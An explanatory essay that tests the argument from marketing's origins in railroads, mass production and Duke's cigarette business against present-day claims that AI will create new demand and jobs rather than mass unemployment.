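# Marketing's origins in mass production and the railroads, and what they suggest about demand and jobs under automation

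## What does the argument from marketing's history claim?

Marketing is the work of finding, informing, persuading and supplying buyers, and it includes branding, advertising, selling and market research. Histories often trace its modern form to the United States in the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when railroads, steel, electricity and fast, continuously running machines spread through industry. A typical example is the cigarette-rolling machine that James Bonsack patented in 1881. Tim Harford builds the popular version of the story around this machine in the BBC's *Are cigarettes responsible for modern marketing methods?* In his account, the tobacco manufacturer James Buchanan Duke made a deal with Bonsack, could suddenly make cigarettes in enormous numbers, and then had to find people to smoke them.

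People who doubt that artificial intelligence will put most workers out of a job point to earlier leaps in productive capacity, which they believe ended with more buying, selling and employment. In its strongest form, the argument from marketing's history is a chain of five claims.

1. Machines and railroads raised capacity beyond existing demand. An expensive machine pays only if it runs nearly all the time, and a railroad carries its output to every town on the line, so factories came to make more than their old customers would take at a profitable price.
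2. Firms invented marketing to sell the surplus. Manufacturers did not want to stop the machines, so they put brand names on their goods, advertised them across the country and sent out salesmen.
3. Marketing raised total demand. People bought things they had never bought before, and bought more altogether.
4. The new demand and the selling itself created occupations. Somebody had to make the additional goods, and somebody else had to write the advertisements and call on the shops.
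5. AI will repeat the pattern. It is another jump in capacity, sellers will again find or create the demand to match it, and people will earn their living by meeting that demand, often in jobs that nobody can name yet.

In this argument, a surplus is output or capacity beyond what firms can sell at a price that covers cost. If a district's mills grind more flour than the bakers within reach will buy at a price that covers the millers' costs, the district has a surplus of flour. The first four claims require only a surplus of this kind, which is much smaller than a surplus across the whole economy, with too few buyers for everything at once.

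Distribution is wholesale and retail trade, together with the channels through which goods pass from maker to buyer. For example, a case of soap is distributed when it goes from the factory to a wholesaler's warehouse and then to a village grocer. The brand name on the wrapper, which leads the grocer's customers to ask for that particular soap, is part of marketing.

### Where the claims come from

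The argument combines claims from different sources. The first two come from business historians and from economists who study advertising. Patrick Porter writes in *Origins of the American Tobacco Company* that new production processes in the 1880s caused the supply of cigarettes to exceed demand, and that manufacturers then competed mainly through packaging and advertising. The economist Kyle Bagwell gives a more general version in his survey *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003), starting with railroads and the telegraph. These gave manufacturers a reason to look for better machinery for production and distribution, because a large market promised economies of scale, meaning a lower cost per unit as output grows. Manufacturers could achieve those economies only if they stimulated demand, so they turned to large-scale brand advertising.

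The two versions differ on when advertising begins. In Porter's, goods pile up and advertising follows. In Bagwell's, a large machine makes sense only if the manufacturer expects large sales, so advertising may come with the machine or even before it. Porter's version therefore requires an actual surplus, while Bagwell's requires a firm that can foresee one.

The third claim has an older history, partly among critics of consumer culture. The historian David Potter argued in *People of Plenty* (1954) that advertising answers a "need to stimulate desire" for goods that an abundant economy offers and an economy of scarcity would never have made. Michael Schudson, who quotes Potter in The American Prospect (1991) in order to disagree, noticed that people with very different politics and interests shared this idea. They included liberal critics of consumer culture such as John Kenneth Galbraith,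 the Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, and advertising agencies, which used it as a sales pitch to business. All of them assumed that people must learn to want more goods, but Schudson thinks Americans didn't need to be taught this.

### Who argues from history now

David George's *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* is the fullest recent statement of the optimistic case. George is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which posted the essay on May 6, 2026. He argues against the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. George replies that human wants are "anything but fixed", and cites as a cautionary example John Maynard Keynes's forecast that automation would bring a fifteen-hour working week.

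George argues that AI is causing the price of cognition to collapse, and that when a powerful input gets cheap, costs fall, quality rises, more products become commercially viable, and people buy more. George cites the Jevons paradox, the idea that cheaper or more efficient use of a resource can lead people to use more of it in total. Buyers also spend their savings on other things, as when cheaper food left households with more for housing, health, travel and pets, and workers move to the industries that receive this spending. George traces this pattern through farm mechanization, electrification and the spreadsheet, and adds that most of the jobs created since 1940 are kinds of jobs that did not exist then.

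The essay hardly mentions marketing. It comes closest in the passage on electrification, where George writes that higher productivity brought more manufacturing, "more salespeople, more lending, and more commercial activity". He does not explain why a more productive economy should need more salespeople, which the story of Duke and the cigarette machine would explain.

George concedes that AI will eliminate some jobs and shrink others, and that there will be painful transitions. In a footnote, he also grants that demand for particular goods has limits. A household goes from no car to one and then to two, but a third is probably overkill. He thinks it absurd to suppose that demand for cognition is anywhere near such a limit, given how much remains to be done in robotics, space and biotechnology.

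a16z invests in AI companies, and so has money riding on how the public sees them. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’*, puts the firm's stake at billions of dollars, spread from the developers of the underlying models to start-ups that build on them, and calls the argument self-interested. A public that thinks of AI as a destroyer of jobs will press for regulation, and firms will adopt the technology more slowly. Lichtenberg adds that the conflict of interest does not make the argument wrong. Nor is George alone in making it. Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, has made a similar case on a podcast, and Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, argues that Microsoft Excel made financial analysis so cheap that many more businesses began to use it.

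The second essay, *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, draws its examples from Britain's railways. Its pseudonymous writer, Polemic Paine (2026), was answering a clip in which Tao Lin, a member of Anthropic's safeguards team, said that nearly everyone on earth would become permanently unemployable. In the reply, dated November 19, Polemic Paine imagines asking a navvy, one of the labourers who dug the railway cuttings of the 1830s, what the railways would do to employment. The navvy would probably have mentioned the coaching inns that were about to lose their trade. He would have missed Thomas Cook, who ran his first railway excursion in 1841 and went on to invent the package holiday. He would also have missed the seaside resort of Blackpool, the commuter suburb, the national newspaper that arrives overnight, and the spread of fish and chips to inland towns once trains could bring fresh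 fish. Polemic Paine argues that the people who build a technology know best what it can do, but have no special insight into what everyone else will want once their old wants are cheap to satisfy.

Of the people in this essay, Cook looks most like a marketer. He found passengers for railways that other people built and ran, and a new trade grew out of that work.

Polemic Paine also tries to show where the money for new jobs would come from by following one salary. A firm that replaces an accountant with an AI model saves the accountant's pay, less the cost of the model. If rivals can do the same, competition passes the saving to customers through lower prices; otherwise it goes to shareholders, who spend or invest it. The fee for the model pays for data centres, chips and power stations. Each of these payments becomes somebody's income. Polemic Paine admits that the money spent on AI employs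 far fewer people per pound than the jobs it replaces, and therefore expects a painful interval like the decades from the 1790s to the 1840s, when output per worker in Britain climbed and ordinary wages barely moved.

Polemic Paine argues that even people whom the owners of AI would never hire could still trade with one another by cutting hair, teaching children and growing vegetables. But this second economy could run short of resources if the same owners also held the land, water and energy.

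Others make narrower versions of the fifth claim. In *What comes after AI?*, which draws on a conference with the Chartered Institute of Marketing, Adrian Palmer of Henley Business School argues that new technology raises consumers' expectations and that meeting them takes labour. His example is home delivery, which shoppers once expected the next week, then the next day and now within the hour, with new kinds of distribution work at each step. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas considers a world in which machines can replicate human production of commodities, but human labour survives because richer people want things whose value depends on a human having provided them.

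An April 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sorts the participants in the AI jobs debate into the excited, the patient and the alarmed, and places a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen among the excited. It reduces their disagreement to two questions: when AI will reliably complete many work tasks, and how strong and fast job creation will be. The history of marketing bears only on the second question.

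### Why the claims are separable

A reader can accept any one of the five claims and reject the next, although they seem to follow from one another when told as a story.

A manufacturer with a surplus can advertise, but it could also cut prices, close a plant, or agree with competitors to limit output. So the first claim can be true even if the second is false. Marketing can also grow for reasons that have little to do with surplus. Bagwell lists rising incomes, better printing, wider literacy and the growth of cities alongside the railroads and the machines.

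The step from the second claim to the third depends on the distinction between demand creation and share shifting. Advertising creates demand when it causes purchases that would not otherwise have happened, as when someone who has never smoked sees an advertisement and takes up cigarettes. It shifts share when it moves existing purchases from one seller to another without raising the total, as when a smoker switches brands. A century ago, the economist Alfred Marshall drew a related distinction. In Bagwell's summary, Marshall called advertising constructive when it tells people that a product exists, where to find it and what it does, and combative when it merely repeats itself to draw buyers away from a competitor. If the marketing of the period was mostly combative, firms could have invented it to deal with a surplus, and each could have found it indispensable, without any increase in total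 demand.

A firm can't tell from its own sales whether marketing has created new demand or diverted existing demand, because sales rise either way. The answer also depends on whether demand is measured for one product, an industry or the whole economy. If a new smoker gives up chewing tobacco, cigarette makers gain a customer but the tobacco industry as a whole doesn't grow. If he instead buys cigarettes with money he used to spend on beer, the tobacco industry grows at the brewers' expense. The argument about AI and employment requires growth across the whole economy, which an example from one industry can't establish.

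Demand can also grow without marketing, when prices fall or incomes rise. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one percent fall in price. If rail fares fall by 10 percent and people make 20 percent more journeys, the elasticity is 2. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one percent rise in income. A household whose income rises by 10 percent might buy 2 percent more bread and 15 percent more restaurant meals, for elasticities of 0.2 and 1.5. George's essay relies almost entirely on these two effects. People buy more of a good when it is cheap, and they spend the money they save on things they could not afford before.

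This puts George at odds with the tradition behind the third claim. If people want more without any prompting, as George believes of people in general and Schudson only of Americans, it is unclear why firms had to invent an industry to persuade them. If Potter was right and desire needs stimulating, then demand will not expand by itself when AI makes things cheap, and a lot depends on who does the stimulating and how well it works. The two positions can perhaps be partly reconciled. Wants in general may have no limit even though the want for any one good at a given price does, as George concedes in his footnote about the third car. Marketing would then only have to tell people what else they could buy, which is a weaker claim than the third one in the chain.

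Demand can also grow without employment growing. If a factory sells 50% more goods, but a new machine lets each worker make twice as much, the factory needs only three workers for every four it used to employ. Demand has grown and the third claim holds for this product, but a quarter of the jobs are gone. The sales figures don't show whether those jobs reappear in selling or in another industry.

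The fifth claim adds another difficulty, because the meaning of "surplus" changes between the railroad era and AI. Duke had a surplus of cigarettes, but when George discusses Keynes, he means a surplus of labour, people whose old work no longer needs doing. Finding buyers for unsold goods helps those people find jobs only if meeting the new demand takes human work. In the 1880s, only people could write advertisements or call on grocers. An AI system that can make the product may also be able to write the copy, choose the audience and answer the customers.

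George could also give up the second and third claims and still argue that lower prices and higher incomes will bring new work. Showing that marketing is older than the railroads, or that it mostly moves customers between brands, would not refute that argument.

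## How did railroads and machines create a selling problem?

In 1830 the journey from New York to Chicago took about three weeks. By the late 1850s it took about two days by train. Trains also ran in winter, which mattered even more to manufacturers. Northern canals froze every winter, many rivers ran too low for steamboats in dry summers, and wagons bogged down on muddy roads. Road haulage also long remained expensive. In *The Vanishing Hand*, Langlois (2002) repeats an early twentieth-century estimate that hauling a bushel of wheat ten miles over an American dirt road cost more than shipping it from New York to Liverpool.

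Before the railroads, businesses had to allow for slow and irregular transport. Langlois describes the typical merchant as trading in coffee, sugar, iron, cloth and whatever else promised a profit, because no single product sold in large enough quantities to support a specialist. Warehoused stock covered the gaps between deliveries. Manufacturers owned little expensive equipment, so a quiet month did them little harm, and hardly anyone needed to sell a set quantity by a given day.

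Railroads removed the reasons for this slack. Trains ran to a timetable in nearly all weather. Railroad companies joined their tracks and adopted common equipment and procedures, so that eventually a loaded freight car could cross several companies' lines without being unloaded. The telegraph let a merchant order goods from another city within the day. It already had 23,000 miles of line in 1852, according to FutureBlind's *Book Notes*, a reader's long summary of Alfred Chandler's *The Visible Hand* (1977), the standard history of these changes. Cheap coal freed factories from waterwheels, which stopped in a drought or a hard frost.

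In *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*, Schwantes found that railroad managers resisted using the telegraph to oversee their trains until decades after the Civil War, even on advanced lines such as the Erie and the Pennsylvania. This differs from Chandler's account, in which the railroad and the telegraph spread across the continent "in unison". Given this resistance, the telegraph was probably more useful in the early decades to people placing orders than to people running trains.

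Regular rail shipment made it easier for factories to run all year. Suppose a mill grinds ten tons of grain a day and its canal freezes for a hundred days. The miller must either pay for and store a thousand tons of grain before the freeze or shut the mill until spring. If he keeps grinding, he must also store the flour until the canal thaws. With a daily train, he can keep just a week's grain on hand, about seventy tons, and ship the flour as he grinds it. Because he can now run all year, it makes sense to buy a machine that is profitable only if it runs all year.

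### How much larger did the market become?

Economists have tried to measure the railroads' effect by estimating how the country would have fared without them. In the best-known early attempt, in 1964, Robert Fogel calculated how much more it would have cost to ship the farm goods of 1890 by water and wagon than by rail. He called this extra cost the social saving, and it came to roughly 3 percent of national output. Fogel considered this an upper limit, because without railroads people would have shipped less over the most expensive routes. He concluded that American growth had not depended on the railroad.

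Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, instead measured each county's market. They built a database of rail and water routes to find the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, then used these routes to calculate each county's "market access". This is roughly the number of people its producers could sell to, with each person counting for less the more it cost to reach them. Between 1870 and 1890, a 10 percent rise in a county's market access raised the value of its farmland by about 11 percent. They estimated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent, or 60 percent in the 2016 version of the paper. New canals could have made up only 13 percent of the loss, and better country roads 20 percent. Farmland was only one part of the economy, though, and the yearly loss works out at roughly 3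 percent of national output, similar to Fogel's result.

The estimate rose sharply when economists turned from farms to factories. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) used the Census of Manufactures and allowed for the possibility that many firms were smaller than they should have been. A workshop might be able to turn another dollar of labor and materials into $1.30 worth of goods, but its owner can't borrow the dollar. If a railroad brings enough new business for the shop to expand anyway, the country gains 30 cents that Fogel's method misses, since he counted only the cheaper freight. With such gains included, national productivity in 1890 would have been 28 percent lower without railroads, according to the project's summary at the National Bureau of Economic Research. The figure depends heavily on how far firms were from their best size, which the researchers had to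 infer from census data on what firms spent and earned.

These estimates all measure the value of the railroads, which could have been large even if every factory sold all it made. The railroads gave each producer both more customers and more competitors. If a railroad connects ten towns with one flour mill each, every miller can sell in all ten, and any of them might sensibly build a mill large enough to serve the whole district. If four do so, the district has four times the milling capacity it needs, even though people there eat as much bread as before.

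### Why an idle plant was expensive

Chandler began *The Visible Hand* by asking where big companies had appeared. He surveyed every American industrial company with more than $20 million in assets in 1917 and found that they clustered in a few industries. As Richard John (1997) explains in *Elaborations, Revisions, Dissents*, giants dominated oil refining and steel but not textiles or shoes. Chandler attributed the difference mainly to technology. In some industries, machines and continuous processes had made possible a very high throughput (the volume of goods passing through a plant in a given time). In others, nobody had found a way to speed up production as much.

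High throughput lowers the cost of each unit because it spreads fixed costs, which a firm pays however much it makes, over more units. Suppose a plant has fixed costs of $10,000 a year and spends 10 cents on labor and materials for each unit. If it makes 20,000 units a year, each costs 60 cents, including 50 cents of fixed costs. If it makes 100,000, each costs 20 cents, including 10 cents of fixed costs.

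Suppose the product sells for 25 cents. The plant breaks even at about 67,000 units. If it sells 100,000, it earns $5,000 a year, and if it sells 50,000, it loses $2,500. Shutting down would be worse, since the owner would still owe the $10,000. This is also why price wars could last so long. Even at 15 cents, an owner who sells 100,000 units loses $5,000, half of what he would lose by stopping. He is better off closing only when the price drops below 10 cents. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie made the same point in an 1889 essay, when he wrote that a manufacturer with millions invested lost less by running at a loss than by cutting production.

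An owner in this position needs steady sales as much as good machines. Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin (2002), in *Beyond Markets and Hierarchies*, regard this as Chandler's main insight. To get the low costs that a large plant made possible, a firm had to keep supplies from running short and output from piling up unsold. In Chandler's account, the successful firms therefore took over their own purchasing and distribution and hired salaried managers to coordinate both with the factory. Most did this after 1880, when the rail and telegraph networks were nearly complete.

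However, the example places all the fixed cost in the factory, which is misleading for some trades. FutureBlind notes that the new machines for packaged goods were not expensive, and that their builders were eager to sell them to anyone. Newcomers found it hard to copy the national sales organizations that the first firms had built. In these industries, the sales offices and their staff must have made up much of the fixed cost. Firms set up the offices to keep the machines busy, then needed a large volume of sales to pay for them. The railroads fit the example better, since about two-thirds of their total cost in the 1880s was fixed.

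### What wholesalers could not do

Manufacturers already had wholesalers to sell for them. By the 1870s nearly all American wholesalers were jobbers, who bought goods outright from manufacturers and resold them to shopkeepers. Their salesmen traveled to country stores that had once had to send someone to the city to buy stock. Jobbers could handle almost anything that kept on a shelf. This system worked well enough for most manufacturers, but Chandler identified some goods for which it did not.

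Cheap packaged goods such as matches, flour, soap and canned food were among them. They came from continuous-process machines, which took in raw material at one end and turned out finished goods at the other with little handling. *The Rise of Big Business*, an encyclopedia article based on *The Visible Hand*, gives the example of the Diamond Match Company. Within a decade of its founding in 1881, Diamond could fill two million matchboxes a day with 75 workers, where older methods would have taken 500. Jobbers could carry the matches, and Diamond continued to sell to them. But a jobber stocked many makers' goods and had little reason to care whose matches a grocer bought. He ordered when his own shelves ran low, which might not be when the factory needed to ship. Manufacturers therefore took over branding and advertising and set up sales offices to manage the flow of goods, often leaving physical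 delivery to the jobbers.

Fresh meat posed a different problem. Gustavus Swift, a Massachusetts butcher who began buying cattle in Chicago in 1875, realized that shipping live animals east meant paying freight on a lot of hide and guts. If he slaughtered the cattle in Chicago and sent the beef in refrigerated railcars, he could undersell the local butchers. But the beef needed ice on the way and a cold room when it arrived, and ordinary wholesalers had neither. A wholesaler who built a cold store for Chicago beef would also have become dependent on Swift, because he could not easily use it for anything else. Lamoreaux and colleagues describe the same problem for suppliers, who hesitate to invest in equipment that only one customer can use.

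The railroads made things harder for Swift because they earned more by hauling whole animals and had already paid for the cattle cars. Every Goddamn Day (2019), a Chicago blog, quotes Swift's son recalling that his father had to buy the rights to cut ice from lakes in Illinois and Wisconsin, and then develop icing stations all the way to the East because the railroads refused to build them. Some shops put up signs promising that they sold no Chicago meat, and Swift won their customers with lower prices. By 1886 his company was slaughtering more than 400,000 cattle a year and employing about 1,600 people, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Swift & Co*.

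*Food products*, a later account, describes how the company eventually matched its shipments closely to sales. It had more than 6,000 refrigerator cars. Retailers in larger towns bought from its branch houses. Smaller towns shared a car, usually once a week, and salesmen collected their orders before workers loaded it, so the meat had buyers before it left the plant.

New Yorkers already ate beef, but Swift had a serious problem selling it to them because he needed a channel that could deliver it before it spoiled. Most of what he built was for distribution rather than persuasion. In the argument from marketing's history, he is therefore a poor example of a manufacturer who had to create wants.

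Makers of complicated machines had to do more explaining. Before spending more than $100 on one of Cyrus McCormick's reapers, a farmer wanted to see it cut grain. He also needed time to pay, preferably until after the harvest, and somebody to repair the machine if it broke while the wheat was ripe. Buyers of Singer sewing machines made the same demands. Most jobbers had no trained staff to give demonstrations, no stock of spare parts, and no wish to lend money to strangers for a year. Leaving the job to independent dealers was also risky. The economist Oliver Williamson, whose theory Lamoreaux and colleagues summarize, pointed out that one dealer's bad repairs can damage a product's reputation everywhere, which gives careful dealers less reason to spend money on doing the work well.

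Singer dealt with this by opening its own branches. In the twentieth century, the makers of automobiles, vacuum cleaners and washing machines mostly used long-term contracts with independent dealers instead, and controlled them with incentives and threats.

### Was there really a surplus?

American wholesale prices fell by about half between 1873 and 1896, while manufacturing output more than doubled. The price of steel rails fell from about $120 a ton to less than $30, and production rose roughly tenfold. People at the time often called this overproduction.

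David Wells, a former federal revenue official, gave a well-known account of the selling problem in *Recent Economic Changes* (1889). He blamed much of the trouble since 1873 on how quickly machinery, steamships and railroads had cheapened production and transport. Wells did not think the world could have too much of everything while so many people went without necessities. He used "overproduction" to mean almost exactly the kind of surplus that the argument's first claim depends on.

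Falling prices alone don't prove there was a surplus, even in this sense, because costs were falling too. In the example above, a plant that runs full can make money at 25 cents, while an old-fashioned competitor with costs of 60 cents goes bankrupt. The competitor would say the market was flooded, but the new plant's owner and customers would disagree. Prices in general also fell because the money supply grew more slowly than the supply of goods, which can happen even when every factory can sell its output. And since output rose for more than twenty years, buyers must have taken most of it. Many bought more just because prices were low, and no one had to invent a new want for them.

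Chandler had earlier put more stress on growing demand. In *The Beginnings of “Big Business” in American Industry* (1959), he described the big companies of the 1880s and 1890s as primarily a response to urban markets, which the railroads had enlarged. He thought technology became the dominant influence only in the twentieth century. On that view, many firms expanded because they saw demand for their goods, and only some fit the popular story of machines that suddenly produced unwanted goods.

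Some industries nevertheless had real surpluses, especially in the depressions that followed the financial panics of 1873 and 1893. Railroad companies built duplicate lines, and more miles of track were in bankruptcy in the 1890s than in any other decade. Steelmakers and other manufacturers with costly new plants faced the choice that Carnegie described, and kept producing at prices below their full costs.

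### What firms tried besides marketing

Cutting prices was the obvious response, and it often worked for the firm with the lowest costs. But when all the plants in an industry had similar costs, each firm's cut forced the others to follow, which could be disastrous for the industry. So competitors tried to agree on prices or on how much each would produce. The railroads went furthest, creating formal federations with their own legislative, executive and judicial bodies. But any member with spare capacity could profit by secretly undercutting the rest, and American courts generally refused to enforce these agreements. The Sherman Act of 1890 then made many of them illegal. Cartels lasted longer in Germany, where courts upheld such contracts.

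Other firms looked for buyers abroad. American refiners exported more than half of their kerosene in the 1870s and 1880s. Several companies that had built their own sales organizations at home, including Singer, were among the world's first multinationals.

When agreements failed, competitors often merged. FutureBlind describes the usual path, in which a trade association that ran a cartel became a trust or a holding company, which put the member firms under one legal owner. The largest wave of mergers came after the depression of the 1890s. In *The Great Merger Movement in American Business* (1985), Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into combinations between 1895 and 1904. Of the 93 combinations whose market share she could trace, 72 controlled at least 40 percent of their industry and 42 controlled at least 70 percent. She found that mergers were especially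 likely where firms made nearly identical goods, had high fixed costs and had expanded quickly just before the panic of 1893. The fixed-cost example predicts a price war under these conditions.

The law helped turn cartels into mergers. Courts would not enforce cartel agreements, but an 1895 Supreme Court decision about the sugar industry seemed to permit holding companies. After 1899, lawyers were advising clients to give up their cartels and consolidate into a single company.

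Merging and marketing were partly substitutes. In the early 1890s the leading flour millers of Minneapolis and elsewhere considered a merger, but not all of the large companies would join. According to *The Rise of Big Business*, large millers then turned to selling packaged flour under brand names to stay ahead of the competition. They would have had less need for brands if the merger had gone through. Other firms both merged and advertised. Henry Crowell automated his oatmeal mill in 1882, advertised oats to people who thought of them as animal feed, and combined with several competitors in 1888. The leading cigarette makers, including Duke, advertised heavily and then merged in 1890.

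### Objections to Chandler

Before Chandler, most historians thought the mergers were economically wasteful and morally suspect. Chandler considered them a reasonable response to new technology and larger markets. But he thought a merged company lasted only if it reorganized its plants, combined production with distribution and built up a staff of managers, and only in an industry where large volumes lowered unit costs. The early trusts in oil, cottonseed oil and lead prospered, while those in whiskey, sugar and wallpaper did less well.

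Lamoreaux and colleagues object that Chandler's account is mostly description. He saw that large integrated companies dominated certain industries and inferred that they were more efficient, but he had no theory of why managers should coordinate the flow of goods better than markets. He therefore could not properly consider other explanations, such as barriers that kept out competitors who were at least as efficient. The long survival of companies with national sales networks fits either explanation. A network of offices might have reduced the cost of getting soap to a grocer, or it might simply have cost more than any newcomer could afford.

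They also object that Chandler wrote as if the large corporation were the end point of history. In the 1980s and 1990s many such companies lost ground to smaller, more specialized rivals, and his framework could not easily explain why.

Other historians have questioned how much technology determined. John divides those who responded to Chandler into champions, critics who found cases that did not fit, and skeptics who rejected the whole analysis. He quotes Charles Maier, who asked whether the state, the work force or entrepreneurial genius might have mattered more than organization, and who thought the question remained open despite Chandler's vast research. Philip Scranton and others have pointed to the many successful firms that stayed small and made varied goods in short runs. A furniture maker who worked to order did not have to keep a machine running continuously, and so did not face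 the selling problem as Chandler described it.

Langlois accepts much of Chandler's history but reads it as a response to temporary conditions. Fast machines arrived before markets and institutions could cope with their output, so manufacturers did the coordinating themselves. As markets grew and improved, manufacturers could hand more of that work back to independent specialists. Britain gives this reading some support. Willamette University's *Chandler's Explanation of the Development of the Modern Business Organization* points out that British manufacturers already had a dense network of suppliers and made less use of mass production. British companies integrated more slowly, and their founding families kept running them with far fewer managers.

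## What did cigarette makers do when machines outran demand?

According to Porter, who worked from court testimony, trade journals and company letters, James Duke began his advertising drive in 1883, while people still rolled all his cigarettes by hand, and moved most of the work to machines only in 1885. Popular accounts of the cigarette business, including Harford's, put the machine first and the advertising second.

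Duke's family firm in Durham, North Carolina, made smoking tobacco, but it could not catch up with a local rival that sold the famous Bull Durham brand. In 1881 Duke talked his partners into trying cigarettes. Most American men who used tobacco chewed it or smoked cigars, and the companies that made cigarettes treated them as a sideline. Hardly anyone in North Carolina had the skill to roll cigarettes, so Duke brought in about 125 Jewish immigrants from New York.

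The first two years were nearly a disaster. The government was considering cutting the cigarette tax from $1.75 to 50 cents per thousand, and dealers who stocked up before the cut stood to lose the difference. Duke's brands were new, so many dealers didn't order them. He had to close the factory, with a warehouse full of unsold cigarettes.

The tax cut became law in March 1883 and took effect in May. Duke immediately halved his price for a pack of ten, from 10 cents to 5, provided that wholesalers took at least three-quarters of each order after the tax fell. The lower tax saved only one and a quarter cents a pack, a quarter of the reduction. He sold off the old stock at a loss, advertised heavily and reopened the factory. The experience persuaded him to keep advertising, because high sales held down the cost of making each cigarette. He later bought 380,000 chairs, had an advertisement for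 his Cameo brand painted on the backs, and placed them in cigar stores across the country.

A tax bill caused Duke's surplus in 1883, and it is hard to tell how much his advertising helped clear it because he had just halved the price.

### Duke adopts the machine

Allen & Ginter of Richmond, one of the leading makers, tried James Bonsack's machine before Duke did and soon gave it up. The machine did not work perfectly, and the firm thought smokers would object to machine-made cigarettes. Duke was more willing to take the risk. According to Facing South's *'No end of trouble'* (2022), his hand rollers were making 250,000 cigarettes a day in 1883 and still could not meet demand. This fits Bagwell's version of the sequence better than the popular one. In Bagwell's version, a firm wants the machine because it expects large sales.

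Mechanics worked on the machine until it ran reliably. In 1885 Duke signed a contract with the Bonsack company, promising to use its machine even on his best brands. In return he paid 24 cents per thousand cigarettes instead of the usual 30 or 33. He kept the machines secret, and the public didn't learn for years how widely cigarette makers used them.

One machine made 100,000 to 120,000 cigarettes a day, as many as 40 to 50 hand rollers. Labor costs fell from about 96 cents per thousand cigarettes in 1876 to about 8 cents in 1895. The saving was large for the manufacturer but came to less than one cent on a pack of ten, which already sold for a nickel. Porter argues that this left the companies almost no room to compete on price. They all sold similar cigarettes made at similar cost, so they competed through packaging and advertising instead.

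Cigarette makers had more options than Porter allows. *Tobacco Industry in the United States*, a 1907 study by the economist Meyer Jacobstein, records that a newcomer, the National Cigarette and Tobacco Company, sold twenty cigarettes for a nickel in the 1890s. The leading firms could also have put more cigarettes in each pack, but they spent the money on winning customers from one another.

In 1889 Duke's company spent $800,000 on advertising, 20 percent of its gross sales. The economic historian Leslie Hannah (2005), in *The Whig Fable of American Tobacco, 1895-1913*, puts its output that year at 834 million cigarettes, all made on 24 Bonsack machines. If the whole advertising budget went on cigarettes, it came to about 96 cents per thousand, the same as the labor cost of rolling them by hand. The machine had made cigarettes far cheaper to produce, but advertising Duke's brands used up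 most of the saving.

### Why the rivals merged

The number of cigarettes on which manufacturers paid tax rose by 281 percent between 1879 and 1884, by 137 percent in the next five years, and by 48 percent in the five years after that. Porter concludes that the market was leveling off just as machine production began. The percentages exaggerate the slowdown because the industry started from very little, and each of the two later periods added more cigarettes than the first. But the fastest percentage growth came before the machines could have had much effect.

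Demand was growing quickly, but capacity grew faster. In 1889, about 62 machines running at the same rate as Duke's 24 could have made every cigarette sold in the United States. The machines were easy to manufacture, and competing designs were available. Any of the five leading firms could add several machines and flood the market, and each had to assume that the others would.

Advertising could not get all five makers out of this difficulty. If Duke spent more and took customers from the Kinney company in New York, Kinney had to spend more to win them back, and both ended up with higher costs. By the late 1880s, selling a cigarette cost nearly as much as advertising it, and profits were shrinking. In 1889 four of the five agreed to divide up the buying of tobacco leaf. Merger talks had been going on for some time, often bitterly. One participant recalled that the owners would break up a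 meeting, refuse to speak, and then get together again. To settle how to divide the shares, each man finally wrote down what he thought everyone deserved, and they put the slips in a hat and took the average.

The American Tobacco Company began business in 1890 with about 90 percent of the country's cigarette sales. It got cheaper terms from the Bonsack company, closed its less efficient factories and dropped weak brands. Hannah reports that Duke also cut the advertising of cheap cigarettes to modest levels once the company had a near-monopoly. A monopolist would have kept nearly all the new smokers that advertising brought in, so the cut suggests that Duke either thought advertising brought in few or no longer wanted many more at the existing price.

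In Boston Review, the historian Nan Enstad rejects much of the usual story. Enstad argues that postwar business historians made Duke into the kind of bold innovator that the economist Joseph Schumpeter's theory of capitalism required, and quotes Porter's article as an example. By Enstad's account, all the major producers were using the machine by 1887, another company had a better royalty deal, and Lewis Ginter of Allen & Ginter had sold cigarettes successfully at home and abroad before Duke made any. Enstad also explains the merger differently, saying the five firms wanted more bargaining power over the foreign rights to the best machine.

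Enstad is probably right that Duke gets too much credit. Porter relied on Duke's own testimony for when rivals adopted the machine, which is weak evidence that Duke was ahead of them. But if the rivals had all adopted it by 1887, the overcapacity would only have come sooner. Jacobstein linked machines to merger well before the postwar historians did, describing combination in 1907 as the natural escape from "keen and wasteful competition" that new machinery had caused. The firms may also have merged because they wanted foreign rights, but that doesn't explain why they divided their leaf purchases among themselves.

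### The slump after 1896

Hannah shows that American cigarette sales fell from 4.1 billion in 1896 to 2.5 billion in 1901, when they should have kept climbing if the machine and advertising had together created a mass market. Britain overtook the United States in 1898, and Germany did so in 1901. The Census Bureau's *Census of Manufactures* for 1905 shows similar weakness in the factories' purchases. Between 1900 and 1904, the leaf used in cigarettes increased by 2 percent, while the leaf used in all tobacco products increased by 18 percent.

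Hannah's title refers to "Whig history", which treats the past as a steady march toward the present. Americans later became the world's leading cigarette makers, so historians assumed that they had led from the start. Hannah's figures for about 1912 look quite different:

| Country | Cigarettes per person per year | Cigarettes as a share of all tobacco, by weight | Price of ten, popular brand (US cents) |
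|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 428 | 42% | 4.1 |
| Spain | 238 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Germany | 172 | 10% | 5.8 |
| Japan | 145 | 23% | 2.5 |
| United States | 138 | 5% | 5.0 |
| France | 94 | 9% | 5.7 |

Americans consumed 5.7 pounds of tobacco per person, compared with 2.3 in Britain, but they chewed most of it or smoked it in pipes and cigars.

Taxes account for part of the slump. Congress doubled the cigarette tax in 1897 and raised it again by mid-1898 to pay for the Spanish-American War, taking the tax on a nickel pack of ten from half a cent to one and a half cents. Taxes on chewing and pipe tobacco rose less steeply. However, sales did not pass their 1896 level until 1906, even though Congress reversed much of the increase in 1901. Congress raised the tax again in 1910, by a smaller amount, and sales still rose from 8.7 billion cigarettes that year to 15.6 billion in 1913.

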